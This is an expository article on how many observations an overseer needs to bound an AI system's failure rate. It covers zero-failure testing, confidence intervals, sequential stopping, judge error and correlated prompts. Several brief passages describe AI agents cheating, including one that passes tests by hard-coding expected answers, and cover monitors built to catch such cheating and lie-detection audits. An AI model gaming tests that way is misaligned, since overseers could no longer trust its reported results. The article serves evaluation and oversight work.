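# How many observations an overseer needs to learn an AI system's output behaviour, and when learning bounds fail

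## What it means to learn a system's behaviour from observations

Learning a system's behaviour from observations means inferring, from a limited number of its outputs, what it will do with inputs nobody has tried yet. AI developers do this before they release a model, and outside auditors do it when they check a developer's claims. They use methods that predate AI systems, drawn from statistics, which covers how to estimate an unknown probability from a sample, and from computational learning theory, a branch of computer science that studies how large the sample has to be. An *overseer* is anyone who watches an AI system to predict or certify its behaviour. An *observation* is one input together with the output the system returned.

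### A source that returns outputs with certain probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. In the process described in *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A program called the decoder then picks one token, usually with a pseudo-random number generator, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats for the next token. The same input can therefore lead to many outputs, whose probabilities make up the system's *output distribution* for that input.

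A model gives the same output each time if the input, the state of the random number generator and the exact numerical conditions are all fixed. Customers of a commercial service can rarely fix all of these. Many services offer a setting, temperature zero, at which the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token. Even then, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the same prompt can yield different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch with other requests. Computers round sums differently when they add the terms in a different order, and a difference in the last digit can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen.

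Agents vary for further reasons. An agent is a model that also calls tools, reads what they return and acts again, so a changed database entry or a web page that fails to load can alter everything that follows. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-support agent receives the same complaint twice, and checks the account in one run but escalates to a human in the other. For an agent, one observation is one complete run. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) defines behaviour as the patterns of action that arise between an agent and its environment. A result from one environment therefore need not hold in another.

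An overseer also needs a judge to decide whether an output shows the behaviour in question. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) describes an evaluation in three steps: an input is drawn at random, the system returns an output, and a judge, who may be a person or a program, turns the two into a verdict such as pass or fail. All later calculations depend on these verdicts, so more observations cannot correct a poor judge's errors. Cherep and colleagues describe two coding agents whose work passes every test, one because it fixed the bug and the other because it hard-coded the expected answers for the failing cases. A judge that looks only at the test results will always give both agents the same score.

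### What the overseer has to work with

The most limited source of observations is a log of what people asked and what the system returned. The inputs come from real use, which is a considerable advantage, but the overseer cannot test situations that no user has yet produced. An overseer who can choose inputs and read the outputs has black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

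Some services also report the probability that the model assigned to each output token and to a few alternatives. Multiplying the probabilities of an output's tokens gives the probability of the whole output, which might otherwise take thousands of repeated runs to estimate. Not all services report these probabilities. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists services from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek that report up to 20 alternatives per position, and Alibaba's Qwen with up to 5, while *LLMbench* (2026) notes that Anthropic's public interface returned none at the time of writing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 164 of 710 working endpoints (23 per cent) returned them on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The reported probabilities cover only the most likely tokens at each position and, as *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) points out,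 only the sequence that the model produced.

An overseer who has a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its computation, can run the model as often as the hardware allows, inspect its internal activations and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "white-box" for full access to a model's internals and "grey-box" for a middle ground that includes token probabilities and some fine-tuning. The terms are not settled, and in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) an investigator with grey-box access has logs, system prompts and records of tool calls but cannot see any of the model's internals.

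More observations can make up for limited access to a system on some tasks but not others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was large enough, while seeing the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The outputs already contain the information needed for this task, because the gap is the difference between two averages of outputs. Another task was to detect when a developer had replaced the model's real response with its response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions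 did no better than guessing, however many queries they had.

Lie detection in large language models fell in between. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, slightly better than the 0.90 they scored with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. Internal access made up for fewer transcripts only on the kind of lie the auditors had trained on. With full access and all the data, they scored 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others. An overseer who wants to know a rate faces a problem like the first task, and mainly needs observations.

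### Accuracy, confidence and distance

The simplest random source is a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability p. If heads stands for "this output shows the unwanted behaviour", p is the system's *failure rate*. The overseer tosses the coin n times and estimates p by the share of heads.

That estimate will nearly always be slightly off, and occasionally an unlucky run of tosses will put it far off. The overseer therefore fixes two numbers in advance. The *accuracy* ε is the largest error they will allow in the estimate, and the *failure probability* δ is the largest chance they will accept of exceeding that error. Suppose ε is 0.05, δ is 0.01 and the coin lands heads in 30 per cent of the tosses. The overseer then reports that p lies between 0.25 and 0.35, using a procedure that has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The *sample complexity* of the task is the smallest n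 that guarantees this accuracy and failure probability for every value of p. Here δ is the chance of an unlucky run of tosses, not the chance that the system misbehaves, which is p.

Learning theorists call a guarantee of this form "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. The number of observations needed depends heavily on what the learner can assume beforehand. *Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of a learner that must find a rule over 30 yes-or-no features and get at most 5 per cent of cases wrong, with 99 per cent confidence. If the rule is known to be a simple conjunction, such as "feature 3 and not feature 8", 752 examples suffice. If it could be any rule over those features, the same formula gives 14,885,222,452 examples, about fourteen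 times the number of possible inputs.

With more than two possible outputs, the error in an estimate needs a measure that covers all of them together. The usual one is *total variation distance*, which Clément Canonne's lecture *Learning and testing probability distributions* defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any one event. It equals half the sum of the differences over all single outcomes x:

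d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

A fair coin and one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time differ by 0.1 on heads and by 0.1 on tails, so the distance between them is 0.1. If someone picks one of the two coins at random, tosses it once and shows the result, the best possible guesser names the right coin with probability ½ + 0.1/2, or 55 per cent.

Because the definition covers any event, an overseer who knows a system's output distribution to within a total variation distance of ε knows the rate of every behaviour to within ε, including behaviours nobody had thought of during testing. Processing the outputs afterwards, for instance by passing them to a judge, cannot increase the distance between two distributions. *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2024) gives this as one reason to prefer total variation to other measures.

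### Four questions with very different costs

Someone who asks how a system behaves may be asking any of four questions, and answering one often doesn't answer the others.

1. How often does one named behaviour occur? The answer is a single number, the p of the coin.
2. What is the whole output distribution? The answer is a probability for every possible output.
3. What will the next output be? The answer is a prediction, and the measure of success is how often, or how badly, predictions miss. An overseer can know a fair coin's distribution perfectly and still call half the tosses wrong.
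4. Has the system changed, or does it differ from some reference? The answer is yes or no.

Canonne's lecture compares learning a whole distribution over k possible outcomes to learning about k values, estimating a single feature to learning one value, and testing a property to learning one bit. These tasks can need very different numbers of observations, but deciding whether a coin is fair or off by ε takes about as many tosses as estimating its bias to within ε. Testing saves observations when there are many possible outcomes.

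*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) shows how large that saving can be. It examines whether companies that rent out access to Meta's Llama models were serving the original model or an altered one. The method collects outputs to the same prompts from the service and from a reference copy, then tests whether both samples could have come from one distribution. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 outputs per prompt, the best test detected alterations such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark with a median probability of 77.4 per cent. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints, for less than a dollar per audit. The test compares outputs position by position and was much less likely to detect one small reduction in numerical precision, so a pass does not prove that two systems are identical. An overseer can use the test to check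 whether a service has changed since last month, but not to learn how often it failed last month.

The second question is much harder to answer because there are so many possible outputs. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so an output of 50 tokens, or a few sentences, can take 128,256⁵⁰ forms, which is about 10²⁵⁵. At 250 tokens, a length that Gao and colleagues describe as common for longer writing tasks, there are about 10¹²⁷⁷. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish with a negligible probability, and only a few tokens are likely at each position. But even if the most likely token had a probability of 0.9 at every one of 50 positions, the output made up of those tokens would appear only about once in 194 runs, and the other 193 would be spread over an immense number of variants. An overseer who samples such a system a few hundred times may never see the same output twice.

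### Five assumptions behind the standard guarantees

The usual formulas for sample complexity hold under five conditions.

1. The system is fixed. The model, its instructions and the software around it stay the same through the tests and in later use. With commercial services this is doubtful from the start: *LLMbench* warns that providers routinely update weights, filters and routing under an unchanged version name.
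2. The tests come from the same source as future use. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards institute NIST, separate accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. A score on the fixed set is an estimate of the wider figure only if the set is a fair sample of that population.
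3. The observations are independent. Twenty rewordings of one question carry less information than twenty unrelated questions.
4. The overseer chooses the tests without regard to earlier results, and nobody adjusts the system in the light of them. A developer who retrains a model on the items it failed, then reports its new score on those items, breaks this condition.
5. Observing and predicting do not alter what the overseer observes. A published forecast that finds its way into the system's later inputs would do so.

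The first three conditions together give independent and identically distributed (*i.i.d.*) data, meaning that every observation comes from the same source and none affects another. Wu and colleagues stress that a guarantee about average performance based on i.i.d. sampling needs no assumption about how the system works inside, so the same formula applies to a giant neural network and a coin. Without these conditions, that generality is lost. The textbook warns that someone trying to trick the learner could pick examples that never separate a right hypothesis from a wrong one.

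### On average or on every input

Even when all five conditions hold, the standard guarantees bound only the system's average failure rate over inputs drawn at random from some population. A failure rate of one in a million is very good by that measure, but a service with a hundred million requests a day would still fail about a hundred times daily, perhaps always on the same kind of request.

An overseer can also require an accurate estimate for each of several populations, such as medical, legal and programming questions. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of tests needed can grow in proportion to the number of populations, and that it grows more slowly when the populations overlap enough for one test to count towards several.

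The same authors show that testing alone cannot generally guarantee a system's behaviour on every single input. Suppose a system's input consists of 40 yes-or-no features, which allows about 1.1 trillion inputs. One version of the system is flawless, and another fails on a million consecutive inputs, placed at random. An overseer who makes 250,000 tests has at most a 23 per cent chance of hitting one of those failures. Otherwise every test passes, as it would with the flawless version, so no analysis of the results can tell the two apart. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help, because passed tests do not reveal where the failures are. Knowing that the system is simple does not help either, because the faulty version can be built with just two comparisons, which check whether the input is at least one value and at most another.

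A particular kind of knowledge about the system's structure can help. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, rules that output whether an odd number of certain features are on. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would fail to detect a wrong one less than once in a thousand times. Nobody has established a comparable property for language models, and Wu and colleagues expect their negative result to extend to neural networks and transformers, the design behind current language models.

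## Bounding how often one behaviour occurs

Random testing can bound the failure rate p, averaged over the population the inputs are drawn from, but it cannot guarantee correct behaviour on every input. The simplest case is a test with no failures.

### When the test finds no failures

Suppose an overseer makes n independent observations, and a reliable judge finds no failure among them. A system with failure rate p gets through one observation with probability 1 − p and through all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or worse, the overseer makes n large enough to bring this probability down to δ:

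(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p when p is small, gives

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / p

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so about 3/p clean observations are enough. After n clean observations, an overseer can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with stating it formally. Drug companies use it to bound the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature back to 1975. Mechanical and electrical engineers call the same method zero-failure testing, according to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024).

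*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts at 95 per cent confidence as 29 clean trials for a rate of one in 10, 299 for one in 100 and 2,995 for one in 1,000. The same formula extends to rarer failures and higher confidence:

| Rate to rule out | Clean observations, 95% confidence | Clean observations, 99% confidence | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses a day |
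|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion | 1 |

Passing 3,000 tests without a failure is consistent with a million failures a day in a service with a billion daily uses. A system with that failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests about one time in twenty. A system with 100,000 failures a day would pass them all 74 per cent of the time.

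Many public safety tests are smaller than that. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model that produces no harmful output on any of them has a failure rate below 0.57 per cent, or one in 174, at 95 per cent confidence. A model whose true failure rate is one in 1,000 would get the same result 59 per cent of the time. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, enough to bound the failure rate at one in 701 if the model never fails.

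If a test has a confidence level of 95 per cent, a system that shows the behaviour at the tested rate or higher has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. This does not mean that a system that passes is 95 per cent likely to have a lower rate. To work out that probability, an overseer also needs to estimate how likely a lower rate was before the test.

### Measuring the rate itself

An overseer who wants to know the rate, and not just that it lies below some limit, can use Hoeffding's inequality. It bounds the chance that p̂, the observed share of failures, misses p by ε or more:

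P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The proof uses the quantity e^(λD), where D is the excess of failures over the expected number, np, and λ is positive. Because the observations are independent, the average value of this quantity is a product of n factors, each at most e^(λ²/8). If the excess is nε or more, the quantity is at least e^(λnε). The probability of such an excess is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest when λ = 4ε and then equals e^(−2nε²). The factor of 2 in front of the exponential accounts for shortfalls of nε or more.

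Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires 18,445 observations. Doubling the accuracy by halving ε to 0.005 quadruples the count to 73,778. Raising the confidence by cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001, with ε still at 0.01, only about doubles it, to 38,005.

An error of one percentage point hardly matters if the true rate is 30 per cent, but it is ten times the true rate if that rate is one in 1,000. For small rates, the overseer needs *relative* accuracy, an error no larger than some fraction of the true rate p. To estimate a rate of one in 1,000 to within a tenth of its value, ε has to be 0.0001, and Hoeffding's formula gives 184 million observations.

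That is far more than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every p, including one half, where results vary most from sample to sample. Rare failures vary much less. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses an approximate interval for small rates, p̂ ± z√(p̂/n), where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For an error of at most a fraction r of the rate, this works out at

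n ≈ (1.96/r)² / p

When r is 0.1, n is about 384/p, so the overseer needs 384,000 observations for a rate of one in 1,000 and 384 million for one in a million. The overseer will see around 384 failures in both cases, because relative accuracy depends on the number of failures found. Measuring a rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 128 times as many observations as ruling that rate out with a test that finds no failures.

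### Exact intervals for a handful of failures

The approximate interval breaks down when failures are few. With none at all its width is zero, as if the overseer had proved that the system never fails. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, works with the exact probabilities of each number of failures. After k failures in n observations, its upper limit U is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only δ/2. Its lower limit L is the rate at which k or more would:

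Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) Uⁱ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ/2

Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) Lⁱ(1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ/2

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n observations are failures. Kaur applies the method to Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact 95 per cent interval runs from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. The approximate formula gives 0.02 to 2.41 per cent, which is too low at both ends.

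If there are no failures, L is zero and U is 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n), or about 3.7/n at 95 per cent. The rule of three gives 3/n because it assigns all of δ to the upper limit, which is reasonable if the overseer only cares how high the failure rate might be. With this one-sided limit, a single failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. An overseer who wants to rule out a rate of one in 1,000 even after seeing one failure therefore needs to plan for about 4,740 observations from the start.

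A bound applies only to the configuration that the overseer tested. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) computed 99 per cent Clopper-Pearson intervals for one model answering one prompt at two temperatures. They saw no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0, where the decoder picks unlikely tokens more often. A developer's clean result at one temperature may therefore be weak evidence about the outputs a customer will get at another.

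At 0.7, the lower limit also stayed at zero, as it always does when no failure is observed. Plain sampling cannot distinguish very rare harm from no harm, though methods that search for failures or extrapolate towards them sometimes can.

### Starting from a prior

Bayesian statistics gives a probability that the system is good enough, but it requires a *prior*, which is a statement, made before the test, of how likely each possible rate is. In one convenient family of priors, the overseer's earlier knowledge counts as b clean observations. The probability that the rate exceeds x is then (1 − x)ᵇ before the test and (1 − x)ᵇ⁺ⁿ after n clean observations.

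With b = 1, the prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 3,000 clean tests, an overseer with this prior is 95 per cent sure that the rate is below one in 1,000, almost exactly as under the rule of three. To be 95 per cent sure after the same tests that the rate is below one in a million, the overseer needs b + n to be about 2,995,700. The prior must therefore be equivalent to about 2,992,700 clean observations that nobody made. An overseer with that prior was already 94.985 per cent sure before testing. The conclusion may be right, but almost none of the support for it comes from the tests, so a Bayesian bound means little to a reader who does not know the prior.

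Kaur uses a simpler calculation that compares only two possible failure rates. If an overseer considers rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 equally likely, 520 prompts without a failure lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to about 44 per cent. If the two rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the same result lowers it from 50 to 7 per cent. In the second case, even one failure in 520 prompts would make the higher rate less likely, because a rate of 1 per cent would produce about five failures on average.

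The same calculation can take the stakes into account. If a regulator starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, Kaur's formula requires 9,204 clean prompts to decide between a rate of one in 1,000 and a rate half that.

### Stopping when the results look good

The rule of three, Hoeffding's count and the Clopper-Pearson interval all assume that the overseer fixed n in advance. People who watch results come in are tempted to stop as soon as they like the results.

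If a system's true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, a certificate that the rate is lower is wrong. An overseer who makes 2,995 observations and certifies the system only if none is a failure has a 5 per cent chance of issuing a wrong certificate. If the overseer is willing to extend the test to 4,740 observations after a failure, and to certify the system if there is only one failure in total, the overall chance rises to 7.6 per cent. A further extension to about 6,290 observations, with two failures allowed, raises it to 9.4 per cent. An overseer who keeps extending the test in this way is certain to certify the system eventually, while still reporting 95 per cent confidence.

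The remedy is an interval that stays valid however often the overseer looks. Statisticians call such intervals *anytime-valid*, and a series of them a *confidence sequence*. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) defines a confidence sequence as a series of intervals for which the chance that even one excludes the true value is at most δ.

An easy way to meet the requirement is to divide δ among all possible stopping points. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) assigns 6δ/(π²n²) to the n-th observation. These shares add up to δ over an endless test, and each replaces δ in Hoeffding's formula. After 18,445 observations the error margin is 0.025, compared with 0.01 for a test of fixed length. Reaching 0.01 with this method takes about 139,000 observations.

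Hsu and Shekhar use a more efficient construction, based on betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, before each observation, that it will be clean, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly one in 1,000. If the rate is that high or higher, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to one in 20. The overseer can therefore reject any failure rate of one in 1,000 or higher, with 95 per cent confidence, whenever the gambler's money reaches 20 units.

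A gambler who stakes everything each time reaches the target after 2,995 clean observations, the same number as in the clean test, but loses all the money if there is one failure. A gambler who stakes half each time needs about 6,000 clean observations. A failure then only halves the money, and the gambler wins it back after about 1,400 more clean observations. To get a full interval, the overseer runs one such game for every candidate rate and keeps the rates for which the gambler has not yet reached the target.

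With an interval of this kind, an overseer can safely stop sampling once the whole interval is above or below the tolerated rate. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts this rule. However, *CELEUS* (2026) points out that a benchmark can run out of questions before the interval is as narrow as the overseer wants.

A Bayesian's final probabilities don't depend on why testing stopped, provided they stated their prior honestly. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once a Bayesian interval is narrower than a chosen width, which was 0.05 in the main experiment. In nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, the tool would have cut between 57 and 97 per cent of the trials and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. This reduction is useful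 for measuring ability but less relevant to rare failures, because the lowest rate in the experiment was about 5 per cent. When the estimated rate is below 1 per cent, the tool by default narrows the required width fivefold, to 0.01, which is still too wide to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in a million.

### The dispute over life-critical software

Engineers argued about the same arithmetic decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. The usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) did not find this unreasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

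In the same year, Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate very high reliability by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see one failure from a single copy. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and they could rarely afford more than ten.

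Butler and Finelli then examined the possible shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority output. If the versions failed independently, two would almost never be wrong together. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independent failures would produce. Testing also could not rule out shared failures at the rates that mattered, because versions that failed together once in ten million hours would probably show no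 shared failure in a century of testing.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. A system that receives one input a day, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. A language model is more like this case than like a flight controller. An overseer can run many copies at once, so the cost of running them and judging their outputs limits testing more than elapsed time does.

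Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian methods. For an observer with no particular expectations, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a 50 per cent chance of running for another t hours without failing. To believe after 1,000 failure-free hours that a program has a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million, an observer must have started out believing the chance was nearly that high (46 per cent in their example). Repairs make high reliability harder to establish, because a bad fix can do unlimited damage and only another long run without failures can show that a fix was good.

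People drew opposite lessons from this. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe respected engineers who wanted to abandon probabilities for design faults, and others who cited the 1993 argument to defend the existing aviation rules, which prescribed good development practice and set no numerical target for software errors. By contrast, the general industrial standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, though it acknowledges that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way.

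Littlewood and Strigini rejected both lessons. They thought a calculation was useful if it showed how little reason there was for confidence. They also denied having set a universal limit on how low a failure rate testing can demonstrate, though others often credited them with one of about one failure in 10,000 demands. The lowest rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can pay for. By 2011 cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, and the main doubt had become whether testers could trust the program that checked the results.

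They put more weight than before on a different kind of evidence, which supports the possibility that a program has no faults and so will never fail. That is conceivable for a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code. It is much harder to argue for a language model, which draws its outputs at random, and Nazeri and colleagues note that its probability of a harmful output is rarely exactly zero.

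## Turning the count into a test plan and a budget

The formulas for a single failure rate assume independent observations, but few evaluations collect them. Evaluators usually write a few hundred prompts and run each one many times. Running 300 prompts 100 times each gives 30,000 outputs, but a system that handled a prompt badly once will probably do so again, so later runs of a prompt add less information than the first.

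### What repeated outputs are worth

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones actually made. Suppose an overseer runs each prompt m times and collects n outputs in all. Let ρ be the correlation between the verdicts on two outputs from the same prompt, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. If one verdict has variance v, the average of n independent verdicts has variance v/n. Here each verdict also varies together with the m − 1 others from its prompt, which raises the variance of the average to v(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/n. The effective sample size is therefore

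n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the 30,000 outputs carry as much information as 30,000/30.7, or about 980, independent observations. Ten runs of each prompt would have given the equivalent of 811, and more runs could not raise the figure above 300/0.3, or 1,000.

Correlations of that size do occur. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) estimated the effect of correlation from test results using clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Its clustered margin of error was 1.88 times the one that treats all 2,500 questions as independent, which implies a ρ of about 0.28 and an effective sample size of about 700. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the ratio was 3.05, which implies an effective sample size of about 1,030.

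A test with no failures calls for more caution because it gives no information about ρ. Suppose one prompt in 200 always causes a failure and the rest never do. Running each prompt 100 times then reveals no more than running it once, and a random sample of 300 prompts has a 22 per cent chance of containing none that fail. The overseer can safely count each prompt as only one observation, however many times it is run. Counted this way, 30,000 clean outputs from 300 prompts rule out a failure rate of one in 100, whereas 30,000 independent clean outputs would rule out one in 10,000.

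### More prompts or more runs

Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, and only adding questions reduces it. The other comes from randomness in the answers to each question, and it is inversely proportional to the number of runs per question. In one example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the total variance by a third, four by half, and infinitely many by two-thirds. Tripling the number of questions, with one run each, would also cut it by two-thirds.

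More questions may still be the more expensive choice. If a new prompt costs a, and a run with its verdict costs b, the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy is to run each prompt about

√((a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

times. Prompts from a usage log cost almost nothing, so one run of each is best. If an expert charges $5 to write a prompt, a run costs 3.5 cents and ρ is 0.3, the best number is about 18.

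When the answer is a single token and the service reports its probability, the overseer can use that probability instead of a verdict, which removes the second part of the variance. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for the same purpose. In an example with true-or-false questions, going from temperature 1 to 0 triples the variance that comes from the choice of questions, because the system gets each one either always right or always wrong. In a second example, lowering the temperature raises the average score from 67 to 75 per cent, so the score would no longer describe the system at its original temperature.

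To compare two versions of a system, Miller recommends giving both the same questions and analysing the differences question by question. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number of questions needed.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 outputs. A program that judges the outputs catches 90 per cent of real failures (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of acceptable outputs. A million outputs contain about 100 failures. The judge flags 90 of them, along with about 5,000 acceptable outputs. The measured failure rate is therefore 0.51 per cent, about fifty times the true rate, and 98 per cent of the flags are false.

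An overseer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and q the share of outputs flagged, then q = sp + f(1 − p), which gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The formula recovers the true rate in this example, but it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the overseer takes f to be 0.49 per cent, the corrected rate is twice what it should be, and at 0.51 per cent it is negative. Measuring f to within half the failure rate would take about 7.6 million outputs that people had already found acceptable. The correction works well for common behaviours. With a true rate of 20 per cent, the same error in f changes the result by less than 0.01 percentage points.

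For rare behaviours, people have to check the flags. At two minutes each, 5,090 flags take 170 hours, which would cost about $10,200 at an assumed $60 an hour. Reading all million outputs would cost $2 million. The reviewers also need to be very accurate, because wrongly confirming 1 per cent of the false flags would add 50 errors to the 90 real failures.

Checking the flags does not recover the ten failures that the judge missed. The overseer can correct for them by dividing the confirmed count by the judge's sensitivity, but measuring the sensitivity to within five percentage points takes about 140 known failures, more than the million outputs contain. Randomly checking unflagged outputs would hardly help, since only about one in 100,000 is a failure. Evaluators therefore test the judge on failures found in other ways, which may be easier to spot than the ones it misses. The UK AI Security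 Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes using a language model to look for cheating in agents' runs. The institute revised this monitor several times to reduce false positives, and used examples of cheating identified by hand to estimate how much it missed. Because the monitor could still miss cases, the institute presented the results as lower bounds.

Judge error also affects a test that is meant to find no failures. If the judge catches 90 per cent of failures, ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes 3,328 clean outputs instead of 2,995. If the judge also wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of acceptable outputs, it would flag about 17 in that test even for a flawless system, which could then pass only after humans reviewed the flagged outputs.

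Another approach is to design tasks in which cheating is easy to detect. Efroni (2026) considers both human inspection and language-model judges potentially unreliable, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* builds opportunities to cheat into coding tasks in a way that lets a program detect when an agent takes one. This largely removes judge error for the planted cheats, but an agent may still cheat in other ways.

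### Many settings at once

Wu and colleagues prove that an overseer who wants a separate failure rate for each of m settings, such as medical and legal questions, needs on the order of m/ε² observations in total if the settings have nothing in common. In their proof, each setting has a single input of its own, on which the system fails with a probability chosen at random to be slightly above or slightly below one half. The results in one setting then give no information about the others, and each setting needs on the order of 1/ε² observations. Asking only for the worst rate among the settings does not help, because any of them could be the worst.

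For 20 settings, an error of at most 0.05 in each and 95 per cent confidence in all 20 estimates together, Hoeffding's formula gives 1,337 observations per setting, or 26,740 in total. If the settings overlap, one set of observations can serve them all. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a common source of inputs that covers everything the settings can produce. A simple choice is to pick a setting at random and draw an input from it.
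2. Draw all the inputs from this source, run the system on them and judge the outputs.
3. For each setting, multiply each verdict by a weight, the input's probability in that setting divided by its probability in the common source. An input that is twice as common in legal work as in the common source counts double in the legal estimate, and one that never occurs in legal work counts for nothing. On average, the weighted verdicts equal the setting's true failure rate.
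4. Divide the weighted verdicts into blocks, whose number grows with log(m/δ), and average each block.
5. Take the median of the block averages. A rare input with an enormous weight can spoil one block's average but has little effect on the median.

The number of observations this takes is on the order of

(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²

where V measures how far the settings are from the common source. If pᵢ(z) is the probability of input z in setting i and q(z) its probability in the common source, V is the largest value over all settings of

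Σ q(z) (pᵢ(z)/q(z) − 1)²

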